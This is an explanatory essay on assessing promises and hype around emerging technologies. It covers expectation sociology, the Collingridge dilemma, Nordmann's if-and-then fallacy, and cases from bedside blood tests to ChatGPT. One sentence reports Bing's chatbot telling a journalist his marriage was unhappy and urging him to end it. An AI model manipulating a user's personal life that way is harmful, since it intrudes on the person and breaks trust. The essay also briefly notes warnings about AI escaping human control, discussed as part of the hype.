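# How to Assess the Promises Made for Emerging Technologies

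## What is a technological expectation, and why is it hard to check?

A technological expectation is a statement about what a future technology will be or do. Companies, scientists, governments and journalists make such statements about emerging technologies, which are still in research or early introduction and whose uses and effects have not settled. Nobody can yet buy or inspect the finished technology, so investors, regulators and patients have to judge it largely by what others say it will become. Philosophers, sociologists and practitioners of technology assessment (the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform decisions about it) therefore study who makes these statements, what they contain, and how far anyone can judge them early.

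### A blood test announced in 2010

On 7 January 2010, the Dutch electronics company Philips and the French diagnostics company bioMérieux announced that they would jointly develop a handheld device for testing blood near a hospital patient's bed. According to bioMérieux's press release (2010), emergency departments had "a persistent clinical need" for faster ways to sort patients, such as those with a suspected heart attack, and the device would reduce the delays of laboratory testing. It would be fully automated and run on Magnotech, Philips's biosensor platform. bioMérieux would be the sole distributor worldwide. The companies intended to have products on the market by 2013.

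No such product existed in January 2010. The companies had a signed agreement, a development programme and a sensor platform with, in their words, "the potential to match the analytical performance of laboratory systems". The release also made statements about the present (doctors need faster tests, the market is growing at about 10% a year) and the future (the partnership will bring a "paradigm change" in critical care), all in much the same confident tone.

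A year later bioMérieux reported that the partners had combined the test chemistry and the sensor in a disposable cartridge and a handheld reader, and that Philips would now develop its prototype reader further. Philips launched the test on 26 May 2016, three years late. Its announcement, in Medical Xpress' *Philips launches new handheld blood test for rapid point-of-care diagnosis* (2016), did not mention bioMérieux. It introduced the Minicare I-20, which took under ten minutes to measure troponin, a protein that heart muscle releases into the blood after a heart attack.

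The later history comes partly from *Analytical and Clinical Performance of High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin Point-of-Care Assays* by Blanc, Vaissaire and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for bioMérieux. Philips ended the Minicare project in 2018, and the original team continued as a separate company, Minicare BV. Siemens Healthineers bought that company, which had nearly 15 employees (Siemens Healthineers, 2019). In April 2021, Siemens obtained the European CE mark for a successor, the Atellica VTLi, which gives a troponin result from a fingerstick in eight minutes (Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management, 2021). The device still uses Magnotech-type sensors, according to *A Comparison Study*, which compared its readings with those of a laboratory analyser. bioMérieux acquired SpinChip, the maker of a different bedside system, in a deal that bioMérieux valued at €138 million. It announced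 the launch of SpinChip's troponin test in September 2026 (bioMérieux, 2026).

Even after sixteen years, whether the 2010 promise came true depends on which sentence of the press release one checks. The sensor works, and a handheld heart test built on it has reached the European market, but the predicted date was wrong. The test now carries the name of a company that had no part in the original agreement. Its launch does not show whether outcomes for patients have improved.

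### Expectation, promise, vision, forecast, hype

A promise here means a favourable expectation. A vision is a wider and vaguer picture of a hospital, or a whole society, in which the technology already has its place. A forecast is narrower and names an outcome and a date, ideally with a probability, so that somebody can later score it. "On the market by 2013" comes close to a forecast, while the paradigm change in critical care is part of a vision. Promissory discourse is the body of public statements that present a technology in terms of what it will deliver later.

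Writers on the subject do not consistently distinguish between these words. *Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011), which quotes the Philips release as an example, uses "expectation" and "promise" interchangeably and, for brevity, uses both to cover visions and warnings too.

People understand the word "promise" differently, as Nerlich (2017) showed in *Promises, promises, promises* using a Twitter exchange about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science and technology studies, had described David Keith's statement that geoengineering would be "cheap and technically easy" as a promise. Keith replied that he was not sure what kind of promise he was supposed to be making. Oliver Morton, who was also in the exchange, objected that the word adds a moral overtone, as though somebody has done wrong if the thing fails to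 happen. Nerlich argues that ordinary speakers connect "promise" with obligation, whereas scholars in Stilgoe's field connect it with potential, as when people call a line of research promising, and so can use the word even when nobody has made a commitment.

Read as a set of obligations, the Philips release commits the companies to little, since they only "intend" to reach the market by 2013 and the platform only has "potential". But a doctor or shareholder who reads it as a description of potential could easily expect a laboratory-grade device within three years. Anyone who announces a technology benefits from this ambiguity, whether or not they mean to exploit it, because the audience responds to the potential while the speaker is accountable only for the obligations.

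Scholars disagree more deeply about "hype". Kristen Intemann, in a 2022 article, defined it as communication that inappropriately exaggerates what a piece of science or technology may lead to. Harro van Lente, one of the sociologists who began the study of expectations, treats it as a surge of attention and expectation around a technology, whether or not the claims deserve it. The word's early use is closer to Intemann's definition, since American speakers in the early twentieth century used it for cheating and deceiving. But her definition is hard to apply early, because calling a claim hype requires some idea of what a reasonable claim would have been, and that is what is in dispute. An observer can detect a surge in van Lente's sense while it is happening by counting articles or investments, but the count does not show whether the technology is any good.

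The sociologist Nik Brown takes a position between them. In *Hope Against Hype*, Brown (2003) argues that when people compete for allies and investment, their early promises will "almost necessarily" be exaggerated. On this view, exaggeration is a normal result of that competition, and readers should expect some of it in honest work as well as dishonest work.

### Why nobody can check in time

Lucivero and colleagues pointed out that we can tell whether a promise is true only in hindsight, "if ever". Many public promises have no date by which they can fail, so they can remain pending indefinitely. Brown and his colleague Mike Michael ran discussion groups with people who had Parkinson's disease, whom researchers had repeatedly told of coming treatments, and found them watchful and weary. "You hear about it and then it's gone," one of them said. Another proposed that researchers tell only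 their peers about a treatment until it was 12 to 18 months from actual use. This rule would make promises far easier to check, but it would also keep researchers from speaking publicly in the years when they most need to raise support.

Outsiders also know less than the people making the promises. The 2010 release claimed that tests had shown the potential of the Magnotech platform, but it did not describe the tests, so an emergency physician reading it could not tell how far the platform was from a working product. Lucivero and colleagues borrow the term "epistemic asymmetry" for this imbalance. It can affect even regulators, who have a duty to know and access that the public lacks. Brown and Michael interviewed members of the British body that oversaw xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, about the optimism of the 1990s. One member recalled that success had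 seemed "just around the corner" to those at a distance from the basic science. They thought that once researchers overcame hyperacute rejection, the immediate immune attack on a foreign organ, the rest would be "plain sailing". Another member thought that a prominent scientist had raised expectations to an unrealistic level and that the pharmaceutical company Novartis had believed him. Both were speaking after the disappointment, and the second admitted to being wise after the event.

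Speakers also often want support. Philips and bioMérieux were both publicly traded, and the release gave separate phone numbers for journalists and investors. This doesn't make the release false, but a speaker who wants support has reason to choose favourable facts and a hopeful date, and can do so without saying anything untrue.

The last two difficulties make each other worse. The engineers who know whether a sensor works are mostly the ones whose jobs depend on it, so outsiders can't simply take their word for it or ignore them. This is why Lucivero and colleagues assess the plausibility of early promises instead of their truth. A claim is plausible to the degree that a particular audience, given its background knowledge, finds it credible. They ask separately whether the technology will work, whether people will use it as planned, and whether the result will be good.

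### The Collingridge dilemma

A technology is easier to judge once it has arrived, but by then it may be hard to change. Collingridge (1980) gave the classic account of this problem in *The social control of technology*. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's unwanted effects, people need to know that it has or will have them, and they need to be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough. As he put it, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018). By the time they know enough, the technology has become so much a part of economic and social life that they can hardly change it. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, and it is now usually known as the Collingridge dilemma.

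Technologies become harder to control as they come to depend on one another, because changing one disturbs several others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how institutions also adjust their behaviour to a technology and how groups form with an interest in keeping it. Suppose a hospital buys bedside blood tests, closes its laboratory at night and rearranges its shifts. If the tests turn out to mislead doctors about some types of patients, the hospital has to undo the closure and the new shifts as well as the purchase.

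The dilemma is probably too neat. Knowledge accumulates and control weakens gradually, so many technologies will pass through a period when people know something about the effects and can still influence them. Collingridge doubted that better prediction would help, but he did not draw the overly pessimistic conclusion that societies cannot steer technology at all. He argued for corrigibility, which means choosing technologies and policies that people can still correct once the mistakes show.

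Lucivero and colleagues addressed the other half of the dilemma. If a technology can be shaped only while it is young, assessors must work at that stage, when it exists "mainly in the form of visions, promises and expectations". Collingridge's approach can tolerate a false promise, provided the error is easy to reverse. But that is little help to a funding agency that must choose today between two projects, both of them easy to cancel. The agency has to judge which promise is better.

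### How the sociology of expectations changed the question

A group of European sociologists took a different approach to promises. Van Lente's 1993 study of promising technologies described how expectations bind innovators, investors and regulators to one another, because each has a role to perform in the story they share about the future. He also observed that advocates may have to talk more optimistically as problems mount, until the effort becomes too great and the expectations collapse. In 2003, Brown and Michael examined how people remember past visions of the future, including those that never came true, and how those memories shape later hopes. In 2006, Mads Borup, Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente brought this work together under the name it still has, the sociology of expectations.

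Its central term is "performative", which the philosopher J. L. Austin had applied to utterances that do something by being said. A person who says "I promise to feed the cat" has taken on a duty. As Nerlich explains, the sociologists use the word more loosely, for a statement about the future that changes what happens because people make it and believe it. People invest, recruit or write rules because of the statement, and so bring part of that future into the present. While a forecaster wants to know whether Philips would have a device by 2013, a sociologist of expectations wants to know how the announcement affected the two companies, their competitors and the hospitals they hoped to supply in 2010.

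The second question has the practical advantage that we can begin to answer it immediately, but it is harder to answer well than it looks. The partners reached their first milestone within a year, but they had signed a contract before they published anything, and the contract may have held them to the milestone more than the public promise did. To credit the promise with an effect, we would need some idea of what the companies would have done without it.

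Brown himself insisted that performativity has a limit. Expectations can enlist people, but a technology's success also depends on how cells, genes and sensors behave. Gene therapy had looked fairly straightforward for diseases caused by a single defective gene, but unforeseen complications followed, including leukaemia in two patients of a French trial. By Brown's reckoning, six months after regulators suspended trials in response, the British health department pledged £10 million to revive gene therapy research and suggested that clinical licences might follow within five to ten years. The sociology of expectations can explain why the pledge appealed to the government at that moment. Whether the department was right to make it depended on how likely the treatments were to work, which officials had to judge in 2003 with the evidence they had.

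## How do promises bring in money and attention?

In 2003, the British health department pledged funding for gene therapy when treatments were still years away from patients. Much early funding for technology works this way. Researchers have to persuade a funder before they have a product to show, and the funder then needs a way to judge each year whether the money is well spent. Van Lente (1993) connected these two problems in *Promising technology*. His central claim was that people turn promises into requirements, a process sociologists call the promise-requirement cycle.

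### From a promise to a list of requirements

The cycle begins with a broad promise. People are more likely to take it seriously if it addresses a problem they already consider urgent and comes from people with a good record. Funders, regulators and future users then turn it into requirements, such as a level of accuracy or a date for the first trial. Researchers work towards these requirements, and funders judge the researchers by the results. Good results make the next promise more credible and bring in more money. If the results are poor, the researchers may qualify or drop the promise, and the funders set new requirements for whatever is left.

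Funders rarely withdraw at the first poor result. They knew the work was immature when they paid for it, and they tolerate a gap between promise and performance for a time. Sociologists call this period a protected space. *Shifting tenses* (Brown, 2006) describes it as a zone in which future possibilities carry more weight than the less promising facts of the present. A technology that will eventually work may well need such a period, but a technology that never will can also get one, and the two can look much the same while it lasts.

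Xenotransplantation went through most of the cycle in the 1990s. Using animal organs was an old idea that had fallen into disrepute, but it revived when researchers learned to alter donor animals genetically so that a patient's immune system might accept the organs. The broad promise was a convenient supply of organs, and the first requirement was to overcome hyperacute rejection. One of the main British companies announced breakthroughs in its preclinical work and expected to be running clinical trials in 1996. The promise also affected who sat on the regulatory body. One regulator told Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, that the body had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because people were thinking about whole organs rather than cells for treating the brain. But researchers found further immune barriers beyond hyperacute rejection, and the kidney patients'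 associations, which had pushed hard for the technology, rapidly lowered their expectations.

The case also shows a weakness in using the cycle to control promises. A requirement is useful because it is narrower than the promise and somebody can check it. But because it is narrower, researchers can meet it and still be far from what they promised. Philips and bioMérieux reached their first milestone on time, but their product still came late. How much a funder can learn about the promise from a met milestone depends on how many obstacles remain, which may be unknown in a new field.

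### Why rivals join in when they doubt the promise

Van Lente also followed engineers and companies working on membranes, which filter liquids and gases. At conferences and in interviews, they wanted to know what Shell was planning, what Japan's research programmes contained and how far the Californian companies had got, and they talked about missing the boat. Van Lente had expected them to start from a technical problem and look for a solution. One of them reasoned that membrane technology must be something to take into account because Van Lente, someone from a university, was writing its history.

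A company can behave like this without believing the promise. Suppose it gives a technology a one in ten chance of success, and a €5 million research programme would protect €100 million in sales that it would otherwise lose if the technology succeeded. Staying out has an expected cost of €10 million, twice the price of the programme, so the company should join even though it thinks the technology will probably fail. Its competitors see only that another serious company has entered the field, and may raise their own estimates of the technology's chances. After this has happened a few times, the field looks much more promising, although nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

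If a latecomer can catch up cheaply, however, each company does better by letting another go first. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* describes such a stalemate in two areas of nanotechnology, large-area electronics and drug delivery. Open-ended promises were forceful in policy debates, but companies were reluctant to invest in particular products because nobody had spelled out what customers would want. So a broad promise can impress a ministry without being specific enough for a company to act on. This limits how far the membrane story generalises, since fear of missing an opportunity only moves people who think it will soon be gone.

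### Who is most certain?

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, found that people who use knowledge about a technology are more certain of it than the people who produce it. He discussed this pattern again in *The Certainty Trough* (1998). The producers are quite uncertain because they have watched experiments go wrong and know which assumptions the results rest on. The users receive the results without the difficulties and have no reason to attack them. People committed to a rival technology or opposed on other grounds are also very uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, the line starts high, dips for the users (the certainty trough) and rises again for the opponents. In the missile case, the opponents included Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, who favoured bombers and made the missiles' doubtful accuracy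 a campaign issue.

A prominent xenotransplantation researcher told Brown and Michael in an interview that he had never quite understood the optimism of the early years, when heart surgeons talked as if people would automatically get a pig heart at fifty. The surgeons would have used the organs but did not have to make them work. According to Brown, investors and policy makers rarely hear the private doubts of people in laboratories and boardrooms, and those doubts become less visible the further one is from the research.

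The interviewees were divided in the same way about stem cells, then a newer field. A kidney surgeon who had been through the disappointment over xenotransplantation thought stem cells would "move quite quickly", because putting a pig kidney into a person went against basic biology and stem cells did not. A biotechnology researcher at the institute known for its work on cloning had seen the same failure but blamed the pressure on new fields to raise money, and so expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls". Neither explanation fully holds up now, because surgeons have transplanted genetically modified pig hearts and kidneys into living patients since 2022.

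An obvious objection to the trough is that scientists often make the boldest claims. Brown and Michael answer that a scientist can have two roles. She may doubt the knowledge she produces as a researcher, but sound certain when she uses it as an entrepreneur to attract investment. This is a believable description of people, but it makes the model hard to test. If we count every confident scientist as a user and every doubtful one as a producer, no interview could contradict it. The evidence also comes from a modest number of interviews, many of them about attitudes people remembered from a decade before. The trough is perhaps most useful as advice about whom to ask. An investor will probably get a more sober estimate from someone who runs the experiments, when that person isn't raising money.

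An entrepreneur can profit from a rising share price long before anyone knows whether the technology works. If the technology fails, investors, patients and public policy makers usually bear the loss, and by then the entrepreneur may have moved on to another field. Brown and Michael conclude that the market puts few limits on exaggerated expectations.

### Juvo and the taming of hype

In some markets, however, there are now professionals between the entrepreneur and the buyer whose job is to question the entrepreneur's story. *After Hype* (2026), a book by Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, is largely about these people. Its main example is a financial technology company called Juvo.

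Steve Polsky launched Juvo in 2014 to serve people whom banks largely ignore. Many of them have no credit history but do have prepaid mobile phones. Juvo planned to use machine learning on their top-up records to give them a "digital financial identity". The company projected that such identities could add $250 billion to the world economy. According to the University of Edinburgh Business School's *Hype not noise*, this first pitch did not get the attention of the market's gatekeepers.

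The gatekeepers were industry analysts at firms such as Gartner, Forrester and IDC, which sell research to companies deciding which technology to buy. Analysts sort suppliers into categories and rank them, and a supplier that fits no category may not appear in the comparison. Juvo could have been described as a credit-scoring company, a supplier of financial infrastructure or a mobile analytics business. It hired specialists in analyst relations, who advise companies on how to present themselves to analysts, and together they came up with a new label, "financial identity as a service". Analysts endorsed this as an emerging category, *Forbes* published an article about it, and Juvo secured a partnership with Mastercard.

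Pollock and Williams use the case to distinguish two kinds of hype. In the familiar kind, "wild" hype, a charismatic founder makes sweeping claims that nobody systematically checks. Hype becomes "tamed" when specialists turn such claims into a form that buyers can compare and act on. Analysts ask for evidence and press companies to drop their more speculative claims. They also amplify the claims that remain by giving them a category, a ranking or a place on a chart such as Gartner's hype cycle. Companies learn what analysts look for and tailor their stories to it. By one estimate, about 10,000 people now work in analyst relations, full or part time.

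In van Lente's terms, the analysts turned Juvo's promise into requirements, but the requirements were partly about presentation. The label changed between the failed pitch and the successful one, but we can't tell from the story whether Juvo had become any better at predicting who would repay a loan. Tamed hype is certainly easier for a buyer to use, and it may well be more accurate if analysts insist on evidence. The Juvo case is evidence only that it is easier to use.

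It is also unclear how much the label contributed. Juvo's success followed the new label, but the account leaves out similar companies that invented a category and failed, and it doesn't estimate what Mastercard would have done without the label. The book's research also relied partly on people who work in this field. *Research Design and Methods*, the book's appendix, describes how Pollock found the analyst-relations profession's institute when it was still a young network and attended its Christmas event in London. Such access is probably the only way to observe private briefings. But people who sell help with analysts have an interest in believing that the help works, so a researcher who relies on them will hear many accounts of success.

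### Counting promotional words

Research papers allow a more systematic check, because a computer can count the words in millions of them. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, searched the abstracts of about 17 million journal articles published from 2000 to 2024 for 139 promotional terms, including "novel", "innovative", "robust" and "unmet". They divided the count by the length of the abstract, since abstracts have been getting longer. The frequency rose in all 23 fields, and markedly faster from 2023. Business had the highest rate for most of the period, until computer science overtook it. Mathematics had a lower rate.

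This agrees with earlier work on medicine. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Millar and colleagues searched for 139 promotional adjectives in roughly 2.4 million abstracts of papers from research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Use of these adjectives grew significantly between 1985 and 2020. Much of the increase therefore came before chatbots could have contributed to it.

To see whether AI had contributed to the later acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues listed 300 words that are unusually common in AI-written abstracts, such as "delve" and "underscores". Among recent papers in computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics, they compared the quarter with the most of these words to the quarter with the fewest. The first group used promotional terms about 30% more often. Relative to the variation within the groups, the difference was fairly small in mathematics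 (0.31 standard deviations) and moderate in medicine (0.51). Some of the difference may come from the method, since "groundbreaking" is among the strongest signs of AI writing and is also the sort of word that promoters use. Researchers who like to promote their work may also be readier to use AI. The comparison cannot distinguish these possibilities from the simplest explanation, that language models add praise.

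A more basic limitation is that the word lists include "significant", "first", "strong" and "quality", which all have sober uses. A medical abstract that reports a statistically significant result therefore adds to the hype count. Such cases alone are unlikely to explain a rise across 23 fields and more than two decades, but the rise doesn't directly measure exaggeration, because "novel" is counted whether or not the method was new.

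These figures also don't show whether promotional language brings in money, because the papers that Millar and colleagues studied came from research that was already funded. Finding out would require comparing successful applications with rejected ones. Even if the successful ones were more promotional, the language might not be the reason. Applicants with an ambitious project might use stronger words and also deserve the grant, or experienced applicants might be better at both the science and the salesmanship. A cleaner test would give some reviewers a plain version of a proposal and others a promotional version.

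### How ChatGPT got its audience

Abstracts mostly reach other researchers. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) asked how chatbots came to nearly everyone's attention. He examined the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures in technology, and 86 *New York Times* articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. He chose the articles from several hundred search results, concentrating on those about what chatbots could do. He interpreted the texts rather than counting words, looking for recurring metaphors, stories and ways of staging the technology.

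Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot in August 2022, but it gave wrong answers and flopped. ChatGPT, released that November, also made things up, yet it had 100 million users by February. Bareis attributes this partly to how OpenAI presented ChatGPT. The landing page invited people to "Ask me anything", as though a program for predicting text were a store of knowledge. People also learned that chatbots could be unsettling when, in February 2023, the *Times* journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told him his marriage was unhappy and urged him to end it.

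The press also portrayed the release as a contest. The *Times* wrote of an "arms race", and Bareis found that the paper pushed this image harder than the companies' chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper that the word "race" sometimes worried him. But the companies really were competing. Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, said the company could not simply let Bing replace its search engine. The membrane engineers reasoned the same way on a much smaller scale. In 2023, researchers and executives signed open letters warning that AI might escape human control or even cause human extinction. Bareis treats these warnings as part of the hype too, because they drew still more attention to chatbots. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted one of the letters in a speech to the European Parliament.

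The study shows well how companies, well-known individuals and a newspaper supplied one another with material, but it is weaker on causes. Bareis acknowledges that he did not look at investment or share prices, so his evidence concerns attention and not money. He also defines hype as the promotion of an "exaggerated and implausible" development in value, so calling the episode hype assumes that the claims were unreasonable. One of his examples of overdone praise is Bill Gates writing in 2023 that AI was as revolutionary as mobile phones and the internet, which no longer sounds far-fetched.

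Above all, people could try ChatGPT themselves, whereas a doctor who read about Philips's blood test in 2010 had only the press release to go on. Some of the attention must have been a response to what the program did. ChatGPT also came with a promise about the future of AI, but its popularity doesn't show whether that promise will come true.

### Is hype useful?

Van Lente argues that hype is useful because it gives a young technology legitimacy, suggests a direction for the work, and lets companies, researchers and regulators coordinate before a product exists. A battery company, for example, won't design for a vehicle it thinks nobody will build. Tara Roberson, who studies science communication, has suggested that innovators might struggle to interest anyone with less hype. Some historians of finance similarly argue that the dot-com boom of the 1990s, though it ruined many investors, funded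 digital infrastructure that later companies used.

Jeffrey Funk, who writes on the economics of technology, objects that hype diverts money and attention from more realistic solutions. Intemann thinks people would make more careful and better informed choices without it. Factory automation in the 1980s gives some idea of their concern. Industrial robots made better pictures and dominated public and political discussion. Programmable logic controllers, the plain electronic boxes that run production lines, received far less notice, though they arguably changed factories more.

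Part of this disagreement is about the word "hype". Van Lente means a surge of expectation and Intemann means an inappropriate exaggeration, so they could both be right about the same technology. The coordination argument establishes that people need to share some expectation to build something together, but not that the expectation has to be inflated. A defender can reply, with Brown, that where everyone competes for the same funds, an accurate promise will lose to an exaggerated one, so in practice innovators cannot create a shared expectation without inflating it. That may be true for a single applicant, but it is a poor defence of the system, because if all applicants exaggerate equally, none of them gains an advantage and the funder has worse information.

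Critics who say hype wasted money have to show what the money would otherwise have done, which may be nothing very useful. Ignoring bold claims can also be expensive. In the 1980s, British bankers dismissed predictions that computing would transform their industry and saw cash machines as a more efficient kind of teller. Within about a decade, the machines had spread widely and online banking was on its way. Still, the burden of proof should fall mainly on those who defend hype. Coordination helps only if the field is worth pursuing, and high expectations will draw people just as effectively into one that leads nowhere.

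Neither side defends fraud, and the blood-testing company Theranos helps to show where it begins. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, offered investors a future much like the one in the Philips release, in which a small machine would run many tests on a few drops of blood. She told them that the machine could already do this, and in January 2022 an American jury convicted her of defrauding them. Had she said only that it would do so one day, she would have been one more optimistic entrepreneur. A false forecast can be an honest mistake, but the head of a company has much less excuse for a false statement about what its machine does today. Most promoters of hype never go that far. Bareis, borrowing from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, argues that they are not really liars, because they do not care whether what they say is true. An investor who believes them can lose just as much, and will have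 far more trouble proving fraud in court.

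## Does talk about the future keep hype going?

Companies and founders talk about what a technology will do, but so do ethicists, who ask whether it will be fair, lawyers, who ask whether the law can cope with it, and journalists, who report their worries. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, uses "future talk" to mean practices that engage with imagined futures, including critical practices. Many people who engage in it distrust the promoters. The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks they may be helping the promoters anyway, because people who hear experts debate a technology's consequences can easily conclude that it is on its way.

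Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, made this argument about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Enthusiasts expected it to extend human life, perhaps indefinitely, and ethicists had begun to debate who would have a right to the treatment. Nordmann thought much of this debate concerned a future nobody had good reason to expect.

### From "might" to "will"

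Nordmann traced the fault to sentences that begin by supposing a technology might be possible and end by claiming that its consequences demand attention now. By the second half, the speaker is treating the technology as certain. Nordmann called this the "if and then" syndrome, also known as the if-and-then fallacy.

Nordmann accepted conditional statements as such. He considered it legitimate to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The fallacy is to drop the "if" and conclude that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder. The listener then seems to have a duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed.

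One of Nordmann's examples concerns brain-machine interfaces, devices that pass signals between a brain and a computer. The argument is that if such an interface should be possible, the research threatens privacy "when machines are used to read human minds". The word "when" turns something that might happen into something that will. The argument also swaps one technology for another, since a device that lets a paralysed patient spell out words does not necessarily read private thoughts. Nordmann quotes a more careful version by the philosophers James Moor and John Weckert, who kept the "might" and separated the harder task from the easier one. They wrote that reading thoughts might be difficult but that detecting anger or sexual arousal might be rather easy.

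His other example is molecular manufacturing, the proposed construction of goods molecule by molecule. The argument is that if it is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and therefore for a new organisation of the economy. Here the unstated change from "achievable" to "achieved" happens at "we need to prepare". Abundance would also require the machines to be cheap and their owners to share the gains. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the machines work within the period, a 50% chance that they are then cheap enough, and a 50% chance that the gains then spread. The chance of abundance is then 5%. These numbers are invented, but any honest version of the argument needs estimates like these. A 5% chance may well justify a modest study, but it would hardly justify reorganising an economy.

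People can also drop the "if" by extending a trend. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on the potential benefits of brain interfaces. According to the minutes, patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, by 2006, and with "a similar rate of progress" communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020.

The result depends heavily on what "similar" means. If the devices gained the same number of bits every year, patients in 2020 would manage about 22 letters a minute. If the speed kept multiplying by twenty every four years, the devices would reach the speed of ordinary speech, roughly 150 words a minute, by about 2013. Neither calculation gives 2020. Nordmann himself objected that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to transmitting a thought, so there was nothing to extend. He was partly right.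 In 2023, American researchers reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at more than 60 words a minute. That is much closer to the workshop's hope than his tone suggests, but decoding attempted speech is still some way from reading a mind.

### What nature permits and what people can build

Nordmann thought many of these arguments confused two kinds of possibility. Something is physically possible if it does not contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. As far as anyone knows, no law of nature forbids building a diamond one carbon atom at a time. But making a useful object that way would require a machine that places enormous numbers of atoms quickly and with very few errors. Nordmann thought many promises about nanotechnology relied on the unexamined assumption that engineers can build whatever physics allows.

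The distinction helps answer the common defence that "nothing in physics rules it out". That defence answers someone who says the technology is impossible, but it does not help an investor who wants to know whether the technology will exist in ten years.

But Nordmann's definition leaves out a date. If "can build" means today, every emerging technology fails, including those that will arrive next year. If it means ever, nobody can say in advance which technologies belong in the category. It is more useful to ask what people would still have to learn to do before they could make the finished product, and whether anyone has a credible plan for each step.

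Nordmann's treatment of AI shows how easily sceptics can overreach. In 2006, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann accused him of treating outcomes as equally likely just because none was certain, and called the prospect "incredible". Bostrom had asked only that people consider the possibility. Twenty years later, his caution looks better judged than Nordmann's dismissal. Nordmann was right that "you can't prove it won't happen" is a poor reason to expect something, but his own sense of what was incredible wasn't good evidence either.

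### The test from global warming

Not every statement of the form "if this happens, then that follows" commits the fallacy. Nordmann's counterexample is the warning that the sea will cover the Netherlands in a few decades if global warming continues as it is. People who hear this ask whether the trend is real, whether it will continue, and whether anyone can stop it, rather than debating the ethics of life under water. They can investigate these questions now, using current measurements and past records.

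One way to test such a claim is to look, before discussing the "then", for present conditions that decide whether the "if" will come true. Any conditions the speaker can point to are worth examining. If the speaker can only ask the audience to suppose a breakthrough, the discussion of consequences has started too early to count as preparation.

The test works even on Nordmann's own sentence. Seas are rising by millimetres a year, and the Dutch have dykes, so the country will not be under water within a few decades. We can tell that the sentence is wrong about the date because it concerns something we can measure. For brain interfaces, the same test would mean asking what current devices decode, from whom, and after how much training.

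A trend alone isn't enough to pass the test, since the workshop minutes had one too. Climate scientists also have long records and a physical explanation of why more greenhouse gas means more warming, whereas the workshop had two figures four years apart. The test also has a drawback. Some technologies that depend on breakthroughs do arrive, and a society that applied the test strictly would start thinking about them late.

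### What speculation may hide

Nordmann's practical complaint was that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and people who devote it to machines that might one day read minds have less for devices already in use. He mentioned deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes can relieve tremors and severe depression at the flick of a switch but can also alter a patient's mood. He thought it deserved more of ethicists' attention than mind-reading machines because it already changes how people feel.

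He extended the argument to technology assessment in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* (2014). He wrote that trying too hard to imagine plausible futures "may diminish our ability to see what's happening". His example was fracking, which extracts oil and gas by forcing liquid into rock. The idea was old, but he thought it had surprised policy makers because they expected the latest science to determine the future energy supply.

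This may be what happened, but it is one anecdote, told after the event. Policy makers overlook things for many reasons. A forecaster who had thought harder about future energy supplies, and considered old techniques as well as new ones, might have noticed fracking sooner. The story is evidence against looking only at new science, but perhaps not against forecasting in general.

The paper's other main objection is that anticipation encourages an illusion of control. Technologies develop through a haphazard mixture of intentions, accidents and politics, so people who treat the future as something they can design will overestimate their power over it. They also have to judge the lives of future people whose values the technology will have changed. Nordmann called this paternalistic, because those people will judge their technologies from within a life we cannot imagine.

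Nordmann still saw a place for preparation. Firefighters can train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power plant, and learner drivers can expect a child to follow a ball into the street, because versions of these events have happened before. Nordmann would call this the future only in a trivial sense, as the next moment of a world we already know. Rising seas are also part of that future. Mind-reading machines belong to a different era that depends on discoveries no one has made, and he thought it incoherent to try to anticipate their effects.

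The line between the two is hard to draw in practice. An engineer who designs a sea wall to last a century needs to know how high the water will be, which Nordmann would allow. She also has to make assumptions about how many people will live behind the wall and what they will want to protect, though she cannot know either, and by then they may well have new technologies and different values. The charge of paternalism is also rather too broad, because it applies to almost anything lasting that one generation builds for another.

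### Criticism that borrows the sales pitch

Critics can also repeat a promoter's claims about what a product does today. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology and society, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on and adds to the hype it attacks. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to the regulation of AI, including "emotion AI", whose makers claim it can assess people's feelings.

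Suppose a critic warns that emotion-recognition software will soon let employers know what every worker feels. She accepts the maker's central claim and objects only to the consequences. If lawmakers then regulate the software as a powerful reader of emotions, they give the claim official support. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* warns that this could speed up the software's use in sectors where the law does not protect people. A critic could give an equally serious warning without supporting the claim, for example that the software misreads faces and a worker could lose her job over a mistake.

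Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, complaining that academics who speak out about the harms of technology often go on to study the latest hyped product, which few people use yet, instead of technologies that are doing harm now. This is close to Nordmann's point about scarce attention.

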